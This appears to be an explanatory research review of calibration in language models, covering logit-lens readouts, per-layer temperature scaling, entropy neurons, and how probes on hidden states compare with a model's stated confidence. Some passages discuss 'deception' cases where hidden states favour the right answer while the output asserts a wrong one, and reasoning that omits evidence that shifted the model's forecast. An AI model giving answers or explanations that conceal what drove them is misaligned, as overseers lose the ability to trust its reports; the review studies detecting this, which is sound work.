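The logit lens applies a language model's final normalisation and unembedding to earlier hidden states, but training only rewards accurate probabilities at the model's output. The last layers also adjust confidence, often without changing the answer, and a readout from an earlier layer misses these adjustments.

### Why the output tends to be calibrated

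During pretraining, a model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and training lowers the log score of these predictions:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\ln p(y)\right],\qquad p=\mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{Norm}(h_L)\,W_U)$$

where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. Miscalibration makes this score worse than it needs to be. Suppose a model is 70% confident on many questions but gets only 60% of them right. If we score each answer as simply right or wrong, the log score is 0.696. Lowering the confidence to 60% on all these questions would improve the score to 0.673, and this takes no information about which answers are right.

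Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, prove that a model's confidence in its top answer is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no rule that adjusts this confidence based only on its current value can improve the model's log score. The theorem doesn't show that training gets this far. For that, they assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn.

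Researchers tested the idea on trivia and maths questions with open-ended answers, where "Paris" and "It's Paris" should count as the same answer. For each question, they sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning and used the largest group's share of the responses as the model's confidence. They ran more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

Base models, which have only been pretrained, were nearly always well calibrated when they answered in a word, a phrase or a full sentence. This was true even of models with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-trained models were often overconfident. The type of post-training seems to matter. Among three versions of Mistral-7B, the base model and a version trained to imitate example responses were better calibrated than one that had also learned from preferences between responses. Unlike pretraining and imitation, preference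 training doesn't use the log score.

Calibration was also worse when base models wrote out their reasoning before answering maths problems. On grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up much less than 100% of the responses, so the models were underconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a model can adjust its confidence in an answer only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answers it is likely to reach, and with long reasoning it usually can't.

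### Why this doesn't extend to earlier layers

The intermediate distribution $q_\ell$ doesn't appear in the training objective. A simple rule might greatly improve the log score of a readout at layer 20, but training doesn't favor it unless it also improves the output. Suppose layer 20 adds a vector that the unembedding decodes as near certainty in B, and layer 21 subtracts it. The output can stay the same while the logit lens at layer 20 becomes highly overconfident.

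Training shapes the earlier hidden states to be useful to the later layers, which build on them. The unembedding may not decode these states well, so readouts from earlier layers can be miscalibrated. We can't infer from this whether they will be overconfident or underconfident, or by how much.

### Fitting a temperature at each depth

Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (*Beyond Depth Truncation*, 2026) measured this miscalibration while studying how much language models gain from their depth. The usual test is to stop a model early, decode the hidden state as if it were the last one, and see how much worse the predictions become. In an ordinary transformer, stopping after layer 12 gives exactly the same predictions as applying the logit lens there. Dau and colleagues suspected that some of the apparent loss comes from miscalibration, so they fitted a separate temperature at each depth and measured how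 much of the loss disappeared.

Their main model, Sona, is a recurrent model with 543 million parameters, meaning it runs some of its layers more than once. After 16 ordinary layers, it applies one block four times and then another block four times. In its original training, it always completed all eight applications.

On maths text, Sona's best temperature is 1.47 after one application, 1.44 after two or four, and 1.02 after all eight. A temperature of 1.47 lowers a 90% confidence on a yes-or-no question to 82%, so the shortened model is clearly overconfident. The complete model needs almost no correction.

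Dau and colleagues describe this as a sudden drop in temperature at the depth used in training. However, they didn't measure depths five to seven, and the second block starts running at the fifth application, so the temperature could fall gradually over the last four applications or drop as soon as the second block runs.

In a fine-tuned version of Sona, stopping after one application raises the log score from 1.22 to 2.64. Fitting a temperature at each depth changes the scores to 1.20 and 2.26, which reduces the difference from about 1.43 to 1.06. Temperature therefore accounts for roughly a quarter of the apparent loss. The table gives this share for other models and texts.

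| Model and text | Type | Temperature at reduced depth | Temperature at full depth | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sona, maths | Recurrent | 1.44–1.47 | 1.02 | 29.9% |
| Sona, general | Recurrent | 1.58–1.63 | 1.00 | 41.4% |
| Huginn-0125, maths | Recurrent, trained at many depths | 0.94–0.99 | 0.96 | −0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, general | Ordinary transformer | 1.91 at layer 4 of 28 | 1.03 | 16.5% |

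The Qwen result matters most for the logit lens, because it comes from an ordinary transformer whose output is well calibrated on the same text. At layer 4, the best temperature is 1.91, which would lower a 90% probability on a yes-or-no question to 76%. This measurement contradicts the claim in Dau and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary transformers don't have this problem.

The share varies a good deal with the text. For the same Qwen model on maths text, the reported share is 3.3% in one place and 8.0% in another. The model's output is less well calibrated on maths text, so fitting a temperature improves the full model too, which can make the share smaller. On general text, the share for Qwen3-1.7B is 28.9%, but its output already needs a temperature of 1.29.

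The temperatures are also more reliable than the shares. For Huginn, the reported log scores improve by about 0.1 at every depth after recalibration. Temperatures so close to 1 could produce only a much smaller improvement, so the scores before and after recalibration probably come from different sets of text.

### Training a model to be decoded early

Huginn-0125 is a recurrent model with 3.5 billion parameters. Its developers varied how many times its recurrent layers repeated during training, with an average of 32, so its final layers and unembedding were trained on hidden states from many depths. Its best temperature hardly changes between one repetition and 32, as the main account predicts. But Huginn also differs from Sona in size, training data and design, and even when it stops early, two more layers run after the repeated ones.

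Dau and colleagues therefore trained copies of Sona for another 1,000 steps from the same starting point and on the same data. One copy continued to use all eight applications, and another used a random number from one to eight. The temperature's share of the loss fell from 29.9% to 5.1% in the copy that used a random number, but only to 27.3% in the copy that always used eight. In the copy that used a random number, the best temperature stayed between 1.03 and 1.07 at every depth.

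An earlier failed attempt supports the same explanation. They first varied the repetitions within each block separately, so both blocks always ran. This training therefore never included the shortened versions they tested, which stop before the second block. The temperature's share rose slightly, to 34.0%, instead of falling.

The successful training worsened Sona's log score at full depth from 1.44 to 1.58, which may be one reason not to train every model this way. Besides fixing the calibration, it made the early hidden states much better at predicting text. The total loss from stopping after one application fell from 1.40 to 0.12.

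They then trained three small models from scratch, again varying only the depths used in training. In the model trained at depth eight, the temperature accounted for −0.9% of the loss after 1,500 steps, 11.5% after 3,000 and 23.5% after 6,000. After 6,000 steps, the share was −3.7% in the model trained at depths one to eight and 11.8% in the one trained at depths five to eight. The miscalibration therefore seems to develop as the model specialises in being decoded at one depth.

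These experiments are good evidence that training at a fixed depth causes the miscalibration in Sona. For ordinary transformers, there is evidence that the miscalibration exists, but not of what causes it. Dau and colleagues suggest testing a transformer trained with LayerDrop, which skips random layers during training, but haven't done so.

### Changing confidence without changing the answer

A late layer can reduce the model's confidence by adding a vector that the unembedding nearly ignores. To see how, split the last hidden state into a part $s$ that affects the logits and a part $n$ at right angles to it that hardly does, so that $nW_U\approx 0$. The final normalisation divides both parts by the length of the whole vector, up to a constant. Leaving out its learned factors, which we can absorb into the unembedding, the logits are

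$$\mathrm{Norm}(s+n)\,W_U\;\approx\;\frac{\mathrm{Norm}(s)\,W_U}{\sqrt{1+\lVert n\rVert^2/\lVert s\rVert^2}}$$

Adding $n$ has the same effect as raising the temperature. If $n$ and $s$ have the same length, adding $n$ divides all the logits by 1.41. In the earlier example with logits of 1, 4 and 2 for A, B and C, the probability of B falls from 84% to 73%, but B remains the top answer.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that models do this. A neuron is a unit in a feed-forward network that adds a fixed vector to the hidden state, scaled by the neuron's activation. The paper studied six "entropy neurons" in the last layer of GPT-2 Small. Their vectors are long but have little direct effect on the logits. Other researchers had already found such neurons but hadn't established how they worked.

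Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron's activity to its average and measured how much the log score changed. They then repeated the test while holding the scale of the final normalisation fixed. This removed much of the effect for the entropy neurons, and in some cases nearly all of it, but made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons. They found similar neurons in several other models, including Llama-2-7B.

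One of these neurons is especially active when GPT-2 Small reads a passage repeated from earlier in the text, where the model is very confident about what comes next. Limiting the neuron's activity reduced the output's entropy (how spread out the probabilities are) by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the neuron slightly worsens the log score when the model is right, but prevents very bad scores when it is confidently wrong. Training on the log score could easily favour such a neuron.

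Later work supports this mechanism but suggests that it explains only part of how models regulate confidence. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 models to use a fixed scale instead of normalisation. In GPT-2 Medium, three entropy neurons no longer affected the log score, and the ECE rose from 0.019 to 0.034. Baroni and colleagues think this increase is too large to come from the neurons alone.

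Entropy neurons can also occasionally affect which answer a model gives. In *Context Copying Modulation*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025) gave models a false statement, such as that Kentucky's official language is Japanese, and then had them complete the same sentence. Setting 12 entropy neurons in Phi-1.5 to their average activity rarely changed the answer from English to Japanese. When the model had first answered from what it learned in training, it switched to the false statement in 0.4% of cases, compared with 0.2% for random neurons. When it had first given some other answer, it switched in 2.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% for random neurons. They also found entropy neurons with shorter vectors than average in Llama-3-8B, so searching only for long vectors would miss them.

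*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) examines whether entropy neurons explain why post-training changes a model's confidence. It concludes that they can't, because base and post-trained models have largely the same entropy neurons, with very similar weights. But it compares only weights. The same neurons could be less active after post-training, which would make the model more confident.

A logit lens on an earlier layer leaves out the effect of the last layer's entropy neurons, so its predictions will tend to be more confident than the model's output. This effect could contribute to the late correction that Joshi and colleagues found, but it can't fully explain the correction. The correction starts several layers before the end, and the direction they used to improve calibration in Phi-2 doesn't lie mainly in the part of the hidden state that the unembedding ignores.

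### Comparing layers after recalibration

Since each layer may need a different temperature, researchers should fit one at every layer, including the last, before comparing them. For multiple-choice questions, let $z_\ell$ be the logits of the answer letters at layer $\ell$ and $y_i$ the right letter for question $i$. The best temperature is

$$T_\ell=\arg\min_{T>0}\;-\sum_i \ln\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(z_\ell^{(i)}/T\right)_{y_i}$$

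The questions used for fitting should be similar to the test questions but separate from them. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) warns that a temperature fitted on one dataset generalises poorly to others.

Restricting the calculation to the answer letters also helps. A high temperature spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, including many thousands of tokens that aren't possible answers. If the calculation included those tokens, the fitted temperature would depend partly on the total probability of the letters.

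Using a preset temperature for each layer is less reliable. *SpecBound* (2026), which speeds up text generation by stopping early when a prediction seems certain, raises the temperature in the first layers to suppress false confidence, then lowers it linearly to 1 at the last layer. That may work well for deciding when to stop, but Sona's temperatures don't follow a straight line, and a post-trained model's last layer may need a temperature other than 1.

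Even after recalibration, a proper score is a better way to compare readouts than the ECE, because a very high temperature can make even a useless readout well calibrated. For example, the readout after 7 of Qwen3-1.7B's 28 layers has a log score of 13.25, worse than the 11.9 it would get by giving every token the same probability. Dau and colleagues' fitted temperature improves the score to 11.27, but the full model scores 0.61.

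### What a temperature leaves uncorrected

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) explains that temperature scaling can't change a layer's top answer or accuracy, because it keeps the options in the same order on every question. Singh and colleagues often found that a middle layer's top token was an ordinary word, and that word would stay on top at any temperature.

Temperature scaling also leaves any bias towards one answer letter in place. Suppose a lens puts A's logit 5 above B's when A is right, and 1 above B's when B is right. A is then its top answer in both cases, whatever the temperature. Subtracting 3 from A's logit would make every answer right, because the readout already separates the two cases perfectly. Fitting one constant per letter as well as a temperature would correct the bias, and the last layer should get the same correction.

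Other errors need a larger change to the readout. Neither a temperature nor a constant for each letter will recover the answer if an earlier layer represents it in different directions from the last layer, as in nostalgebraist's example of a model that rotates its vectors. This may be why recalibration helps so little in the middle of an ordinary transformer. On maths text, the readout after 14 layers of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has a log score of 9.44, and a fitted temperature improves it only to 9.40. The matrix in a tuned lens can correct some of these differences, so Dau and colleagues treat the share explained by temperature as a lower bound on the miscalibration.

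A single temperature also can't reproduce adjustments that vary from question to question. Entropy neurons may reduce confidence a lot on one question and hardly at all on another. If they reduce it mainly on questions the model is likely to get wrong, confidence at the final output will separate right and wrong answers better than confidence at an earlier layer can, even after recalibration.

With three or more options, temperature scaling can change which answers look most certain. *Rethinking Calibration for Early-Exit Neural Networks* (2025) points out that two predictions with the same top probability can have different top probabilities after scaling. At a temperature of 2, probabilities of 60%, 40% and 0% become 55%, 45% and 0%, while 60%, 20% and 20% become 46%, 27% and 27%. This can also change the AUROC of the top answer's confidence, so researchers should recompute it after fitting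 the temperatures.

More flexible corrections can fix more of these errors, but they also make the comparison harder to interpret. A temperature is a single number, so fitting it to the correct answers adds very little information about them. A full matrix fitted to those answers could learn to answer the questions itself, so its success would no longer show that the layer's only problem was its scale.

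## Internal confidence compared with stated confidence

A correctness probe avoids many of the logit lens's scale problems because it learns its own scale from answers marked right or wrong. Most published comparisons find that probes are better calibrated than a model's stated confidence, often by a wide margin. The margin usually shrinks, and sometimes vanishes, when researchers also use labelled answers to recalibrate the stated confidence.

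### Probes and outputs in two early models

In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu and colleagues compared probes with outputs in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, two models far weaker than today's. They used yes-or-no questions from BoolQ, science questions from SciQ with one right and one wrong option, and true or false statements from CREAK. They measured the output by comparing the probabilities the model gave the two possible answers. The probe was a linear classifier trained on the last layer's hidden state after the model read the question and a proposed answer. Probes on other layers were about as accurate. They also averaged the probe's and the output's predictions, as explained below.

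| Model and questions | Output accuracy | Probe accuracy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | No gain over the probe |
| GPT-J, BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| GPT2-XL, SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 79.7% |
| GPT-J, SciQ | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GPT2-XL, CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | No gain over the probe |
| GPT-J, CREAK | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

GPT-J's probes were also well calibrated. Its outputs were reasonably calibrated on SciQ and poorly calibrated on the other two sets.

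In BoolQ and SciQ, Liu and colleagues found few cases of "deception", in which the probe is confidently right and the output confidently wrong. Such cases should be common if the models often represented one answer and gave another. In most disagreements, the probe, the output or both were uncertain. When the output was confidently wrong and the probe uncertain ("confabulation"), the probe gave little indication of the right answer either, but its probabilities were much closer to the truth. "Heterogeneity" was also common. On many questions the output was confidently right and the probe uncertain, and on many others the probe was confidently right and the output uncertain.

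Only CREAK produced many "deception" cases, and the probe also made many errors on it. The outputs were little better than guessing on CREAK, and Liu and colleagues think better prompts could change the results substantially. Some of the apparent deception may therefore come from a prompt that failed to get the model to judge the statement.

Because the probe and the output often fail on different questions, a weighted average can beat both:

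$$p_{\text{average}}=\lambda\,p_{\text{probe}}+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{output}}$$

Suppose the output assigns the right answer a probability of 90% on one question and 40% on another, while the probe assigns it 40% and 90%. Each gets one question wrong, but their equally weighted average assigns the right answer 65% on both. Liu and colleagues chose the weight $\lambda$ using 500 separate questions per dataset. The weighted average beat the probe in four of the six cases, so in those cases the output contained information that the linear probe had missed.

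The comparison favours the probe, however, because the probe learned from many labelled examples of each task and the model answered without any. To see how much this mattered, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on questions with their true answers. The original model's probe kept its lead only on BoolQ, where it was 1.7 points more accurate than the fine-tuned output. The fine-tuned output was more accurate by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK. But fine-tuning changes the model, so these results don't measure how much information the original hidden states contained.

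### Stated probabilities in forecasting

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, by Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, mainly studies Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained to forecast events. The model receives a question, usually with five news articles, reasons in writing, and then gives an answer and a probability. The probe uses hidden states from layer 21 of 36, pooled over the prompt and the reasoning but not the final answer.

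The stated probabilities have an expected calibration error of 0.093 on 3,020 responses to 302 questions, compared with 0.044 for the probe. The stated probabilities are nearly calibrated below 50% but too high above it. When the model states 93%, it is right 70% of the time, and when it states 75%, it is right 44% of the time.

But the probe and the stated probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758. The probe's advantage therefore comes from the scale of its probabilities. Adjusting the stated probabilities by replacing 93% with 70% and 75% with 44% should remove much of that advantage, although Sarfati and colleagues didn't test this on the forecasts. The two signals could still contain different information about individual questions, and combining them would show whether they do.

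The design of the probe also affects its calibration. Attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token, ranked answers well but were persistently overconfident. Covariance probes, which measure how entries of the hidden state vary together across tokens, ranked answers about as well and were much better calibrated. Both read the same hidden states, so we can't treat one probe's calibration as a property of those states. Sarfati and colleagues seem to have chosen their main probe after testing three designs at 36 layers and seven positions on the same 302 questions, which would make that probe look somewhat better than it is.

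They repeated the comparison with two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, and trained a probe for each on 11,835 responses.

| Model | ECE, stated | ECE, probe | AUROC, stated | AUROC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 0.669 | 0.768 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 0.691 | 0.783 |

The probes also rank answers better here than stated confidence does. Some of that lead could come from the probes picking up answers or probabilities that the models had already drafted in their reasoning. With those responses excluded, the probe's lead in AUROC is 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% confidence interval 0.069 to 0.149) and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval includes zero.

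### Confidence about the question

In the forecasting model, a probe that reads only the prompt, before any reasoning, reaches an AUROC of about 0.76. All ten responses to a question share the same hidden states at that point, so the probe can only estimate how likely the model is to get that question right, not which responses are good.

The probe could be detecting whether the articles seem to contain an answer. The model is right 86% to 94% of the time when the articles mention the correct answer and about 30% of the time when they don't, so a probe that detected this would do well without assessing the forecast any more deeply.

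In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of confidence by sampling ten responses to each of 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. Their probe reads a single hidden state just before the model gives its answer. For Qwen3-14B on EntityQuestions, which asks about named people, places and things, the probe had an AUROC of 0.913 over all responses. Within questions that had both right and wrong responses, the AUROC was 0.650 for Qwen and 0.637 for a second model, Ministral-3-8B. Neither result is better than counting how often the model gives each answer.

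A probe that mainly detects difficult questions can be very useful for calibration, but it gives little evidence that the model's internal states distinguish its right answers to a question from its wrong ones.

### When evidence disappears from the prompt

Sarfati and colleagues also tested whether their probes respond to influences that the written reasoning leaves out. They removed one news article at a time from the prompts of 354 forecasting questions and compared the average of three responses with and without the article. In 460 of 1,303 cases, the stated probability changed by more than five percentage points. In 107 of these, the reasoning changed no more than it does when the model answers the same prompt again.

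In those 107 cases, the probe's estimate still moved by 6.5 points on average, and it moved in the same direction as the stated probability 78.5% of the time. Sarfati and colleagues therefore describe the probe as a lie detector for unfaithful reasoning.

This description overstates the evidence. The model's stated probability changed in all 107 cases, so the output did reveal the article's influence and only the explanation omitted it. The probe also pools hidden states from the prompt, so removing an article directly changes the probe's input. Some of the changes may be due to chance. If three responses happen to be more confident than the previous three, the stated probability and the probe's estimate could both rise even if removing the article had no effect.

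The experiment is better evidence that written reasoning is incomplete than that the probe has found something the forecast conceals.

### Stated confidence as a weak comparison

Some of the largest reported gaps arise because stated confidence is itself a poor measure. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) compares stated confidence with token probabilities on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. Stated confidence had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than token probabilities in every instruction-tuned model tested, by 0.286 to 0.582. Researchers could therefore greatly reduce the error by reading the output distribution, without examining hidden states.

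The choice of baseline also matters when measuring how well confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones. In *Not One Belief* (2026), which studies question answering in conversations, stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.564, hardly better than chance. Three other measures have AUROCs near 0.85: a probe, the likelihood of the answer, and P(True), which is the model's own rating of whether a proposed answer is true. Comparing the probe only with stated confidence would suggest a large hidden signal, but the probe adds almost nothing to the ranking compared with P(True).

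The study then had a user try to persuade the model to change its answer. The probe's AUROC fell from 0.848 to 0.649, while the AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.729. According to the paper, the probe now followed the answer the model would keep, whether or not it was true. A readout trained to predict correctness can therefore partly measure commitment to an answer, and this may only become visible when commitment and correctness differ.

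Stated confidence can predict correctness about as well as internal features do, depending on the model. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, used features from the logit lens, such as the entropy at each layer and the rank of the token the model eventually chose, to train classifiers that predict whether a model's answer is right. On TriviaQA trivia questions, the classifier for Llama-2-13B was 77.9% accurate. The model's stated confidence was 59.9% accurate, about the same as always guessing the more common outcome. For Llama-3-8B, stated confidence was 78.9% accurate, slightly better than the classifier's 78.2%. The tuned lens did about as well as the logit lens where the researchers tried both.

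*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) suggests one reason for poor stated confidence. In its experiments, probes detected when an intermediate step in a calculation was corrupted, but stated confidence behaved more like a yes-or-no judgement about whether the final output looked plausible. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the direction in the hidden states that best predicts accuracy is almost perpendicular to the one that controls stated confidence, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This is consistent with two separate signals but doesn't establish that they exist, because values along perpendicular directions can still be correlated, just as height and weight are correlated even though we plot them on perpendicular axes.

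### Recalibrating the model's own confidence

A fairer test also uses some labelled answers to adjust the model's output confidence, at least to correct its scale. Sarfati and colleagues did this for competition mathematics. They trained probes on 3,999 problems from the MATH dataset and tested them on 580 responses to newer AIME and AMC problems. For comparison, they recalibrated token probabilities and stated confidence with isotonic regression.

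The experiments used the ordinary Qwen3-8B and a version trained to answer correctly and state calibrated confidence. The table compares the probe with the best of the other measures.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, best other | ECE, probe | ECE, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Qwen3-8B | 0.894 | 0.752 | 0.083 | 0.270 |
| Calibration-trained Qwen3-8B | 0.929 | 0.865 | 0.143 | 0.125 |

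In the ordinary model, the probe does clearly better on both measures, even against recalibrated token probabilities. In the calibration-trained model, the probe still ranks answers better, but recalibrated stated confidence has the lower ECE. The size of that difference is uncertain because the paper also reports it as 0.040, while the values in the table differ by 0.018. On problems closer to the training data, recalibrated stated confidence could also have a lower ECE than the probe.

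*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) reports a similar reversal among six measures of confidence. Before recalibration, a small neural-network probe has the lowest ECE and a linear probe has the lowest Brier score. After Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled answers, a measure based on the model's output has the lowest ECE, and the linear probe still has the lowest Brier score, but only by a small margin. Most of the probes' original advantage in calibration therefore came from how their scores were scaled, though the probes may also contain a little extra information.

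### Agreement between layers

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, found a clearer case of extra information in the intermediate layers. They studied when a language model should be allowed to use an external tool, such as one that looks up tennis results or deletes files. Their method, MICE, estimates the probability that the model has written the right command.

MICE applies the logit lens to every intermediate layer and takes the most probable token at each position to produce a rough draft of the command at each layer. A separate language model measures how similar each draft is to the final command. Subramani and colleagues reasoned that a command that forms gradually might be more trustworthy than one that changes drastically in the last few layers. A small classifier trained on 1,500 labelled commands takes as input these similarities and the probability the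 original model assigned to its final command.

They measured calibration with a smoothed version of the ECE that doesn't use bins. They also calculated how useful the confidence would be for deciding whether to run a command. Suppose a correct command earns one point, a wrong one loses $c$ points, and doing nothing earns zero. If the command is right with probability $p$, running it is worthwhile when

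$$p-(1-p)\,c>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The model should run commands that are more than 50% likely to be right if the penalty for an error is one point, or more than 90% likely if it is nine points. The table shows the average points earned with the one-point penalty. The recalibrated output uses only the probability of the final command, with Platt scaling fitted on the same 1,500 examples.

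| Model | Error, raw output | Error, recalibrated output | Error, MICE | Points, recalibrated output | Points, MICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.184 | 0.037 | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.100 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.229 | 0.043 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.072 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.312 | 0.022 | 0.041 | 0.000 | 0.071 |

MICE and the recalibrated output are about equally well calibrated, and both seem much better calibrated than the raw output, so MICE's improvement in calibration alone isn't evidence about the intermediate layers. However, MICE scores more points than the recalibrated output. For Llama-3.2-3B, the recalibrated output does no better than never running a command, whereas MICE identifies some commands that are worth running. Both methods used the same labels, so unequal supervision can't explain the difference.

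The choice of classifier explains some of MICE's lead over Platt scaling. The MICE results in the table come from a random forest, which averages many decision trees, while Platt scaling is a form of logistic regression. When both methods use logistic regression, MICE leads by only 0.016 to 0.035 points. But a random forest given only the output probability did worse than Platt scaling, so a more flexible classifier doesn't help by itself.

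MICE may also have learned which tools the models use well. Subramani and colleagues checked this by training it on 49 of the 50 tools and testing it on the one left out, repeating this for each tool. MICE lost its lead and did about as well as output probabilities recalibrated on examples from all 50 tools. Predictions decoded from the intermediate layers may still contain general information about correctness, but at least part of MICE's advantage depended on seeing the same tools in training.

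### Misconceptions and ordinary questions

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage of hidden states depends heavily on the questions. They reduced each hidden state to a few dimensions and checked whether it was closer to the average state for right answers or the average for wrong answers. This rule worked about as well as a trained linear probe. The table compares its AUROC with that of P(True) for Qwen2-7B.

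| Questions | P(True) | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 0.477 | 0.929 |
| SciQ | 0.952 | 0.967 |
| FEVER | 0.931 | 0.963 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.925 | 0.914 |

On SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, which test science, fact-checking and common sense, the differences are small, and P(True) is slightly ahead on one of them. The difference is large on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. P(True) does slightly worse than chance there, and unlike the gap in the forecasting model, this one can't be fixed by rescaling the scores while keeping their order. The gap depends somewhat on the prompt, since P(True) reaches 0.64 for the same model in another of the paper's tests, but that is still far below 0.929.

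Cho and colleagues explain that a model that has absorbed a misconception asserts it confidently, so measures based on its output reflect the belief rather than the truth. The hidden states may also represent the statement as false. But the classifier could have learned something else from the labels, such as to give lower scores to answers that sound like popular myths. The paper rules out some simpler shortcuts, such as answer length, which gives an AUROC of only 0.54.

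These tests used answers from the datasets rather than from the model. The results therefore show how well each method judges the answers it is given, but not whether the model would have stated the false ones itself. They also measure only ranking, so they don't show whether the hidden-state scores are calibrated.

### How much the labels contribute

A probe could learn facts from its labels that the model doesn't represent. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested an extreme case by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights. When judging simple statements about animals, probes had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on the random model, compared with 1.0 on the trained model. The probe therefore relied on something the model had acquired in training, not on the labels alone.

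A probe that predicts a model's errors may have learned only which topics go along with errors, rather than detecting the model's own assessment of truth. One way to check is to train another classifier on the same labels without access to hidden states. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) does this with features of the text. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the text classifier has an AUROC of 0.778 and the probe 0.814. For one with 8 billion, the values are 0.773 and 0.809.

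The text alone thus provides almost nine tenths of the probe's advantage over guessing. Adding the probe's score to the text classifier raises its AUROC by about 0.04, so the hidden states contain some information that this classifier missed, though a stronger classifier might find it in the text.

A probe needs fewer labels than one might expect. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, a probe on Qwen2-7B's hidden states reaches an AUROC of 0.78 on TruthfulQA with 25 labelled examples and 0.87 with 100. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds its direction without truth labels, reaches 0.80 for Qwen2-7B and 0.85 for Mistral-7B. P(True) reaches 0.64 for Qwen2-7B and 0.53 for Mistral-7B. These results are hard to explain as the probe learning the answers from its labels.

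However, good calibration can be misleadingly easy to achieve with few labels. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) trained confidence estimates with different numbers of labelled answers. When labels were scarce, estimates trained on them alone still had a low ECE but were worse at ranking answers. The paper suggests that these estimates reflected little more than the model's average accuracy.

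Researchers can also train the model itself to state better-calibrated confidence. Xi and colleagues took responses from Qwen3-14B, replaced the stated confidence in each with the probe's estimate, and fine-tuned the base version of the model on the edited responses. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.178 to 0.024 on TriviaQA, the source of the training questions, and from an average of 0.542 to 0.113 on three other datasets. Much of the original gap therefore existed because earlier training had not taught the model to report the information the probe uses well.

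Xi and colleagues also trained a version on the share of right answers among each question's sampled responses. This share estimates accuracy better than the probe does, but training on it produced worse-calibrated stated confidence. They think the probe's estimates are easier to learn because they contain only information the hidden states already encode. If so, the probe contributes something beyond the labels used to train it.

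### Probes on new kinds of questions

Testing a probe on questions unlike those it was trained on also limits what it can gain from its labels. Xi and colleagues trained their probe only on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to the other datasets. These are the results for Qwen3-14B.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated | ECE, probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
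| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The EntityQuestions result is especially strong because the probe lowered its confidence to fit the harder questions without seeing any new labels. A probe that had only learned the model's accuracy on TriviaQA, about 73%, would have been overconfident by 46 points. The actual probe also distinguished between individual questions, since its Brier score was 0.097, while always reporting the true accuracy of 26.7% would give 0.196. On SimpleQA the ECE is less informative, because always reporting 6.6% would have given a lower one.

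The forecasting probe also kept some of its advantage over stated confidence on questions from new sources. Its ECE was 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence. On questions based on Al Jazeera news, the figures were 0.140 and 0.178, both worse than on the original test.

Other probes transferred poorly to new datasets. When Cho and colleagues trained probes on TruthfulQA and tested them on SciQ, FEVER and CommonsenseQA, the average AUROC was between 0.39 and 0.66, depending on the model. On HaluEval, a dataset of true and invented answers, the AUROC was between 0.18 and 0.47, so the probes tended to rank wrong answers above right ones. Probes trained on HaluEval reached about 0.98, so the hidden states contained a usable signal, but in a different direction from the one learned on TruthfulQA. Training on several datasets together raised the average on SciQ, FEVER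 and CommonsenseQA to between 0.73 and 0.91 in five instruction-tuned models.

A probe applied to a new kind of task may still rank answers usefully but give miscalibrated probabilities. Xi and colleagues found this when they tested their probe on mathematics problems. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on several question-answering tasks. Adding worked examples to the prompt generally improved the ranking but often did not improve calibration, and for some probes made it worse. In such cases, researchers need labelled answers from the new task to recalibrate the probe, and they could use the same answers to recalibrate the model's stated confidence.

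## Cases where the internal answer is better than the output

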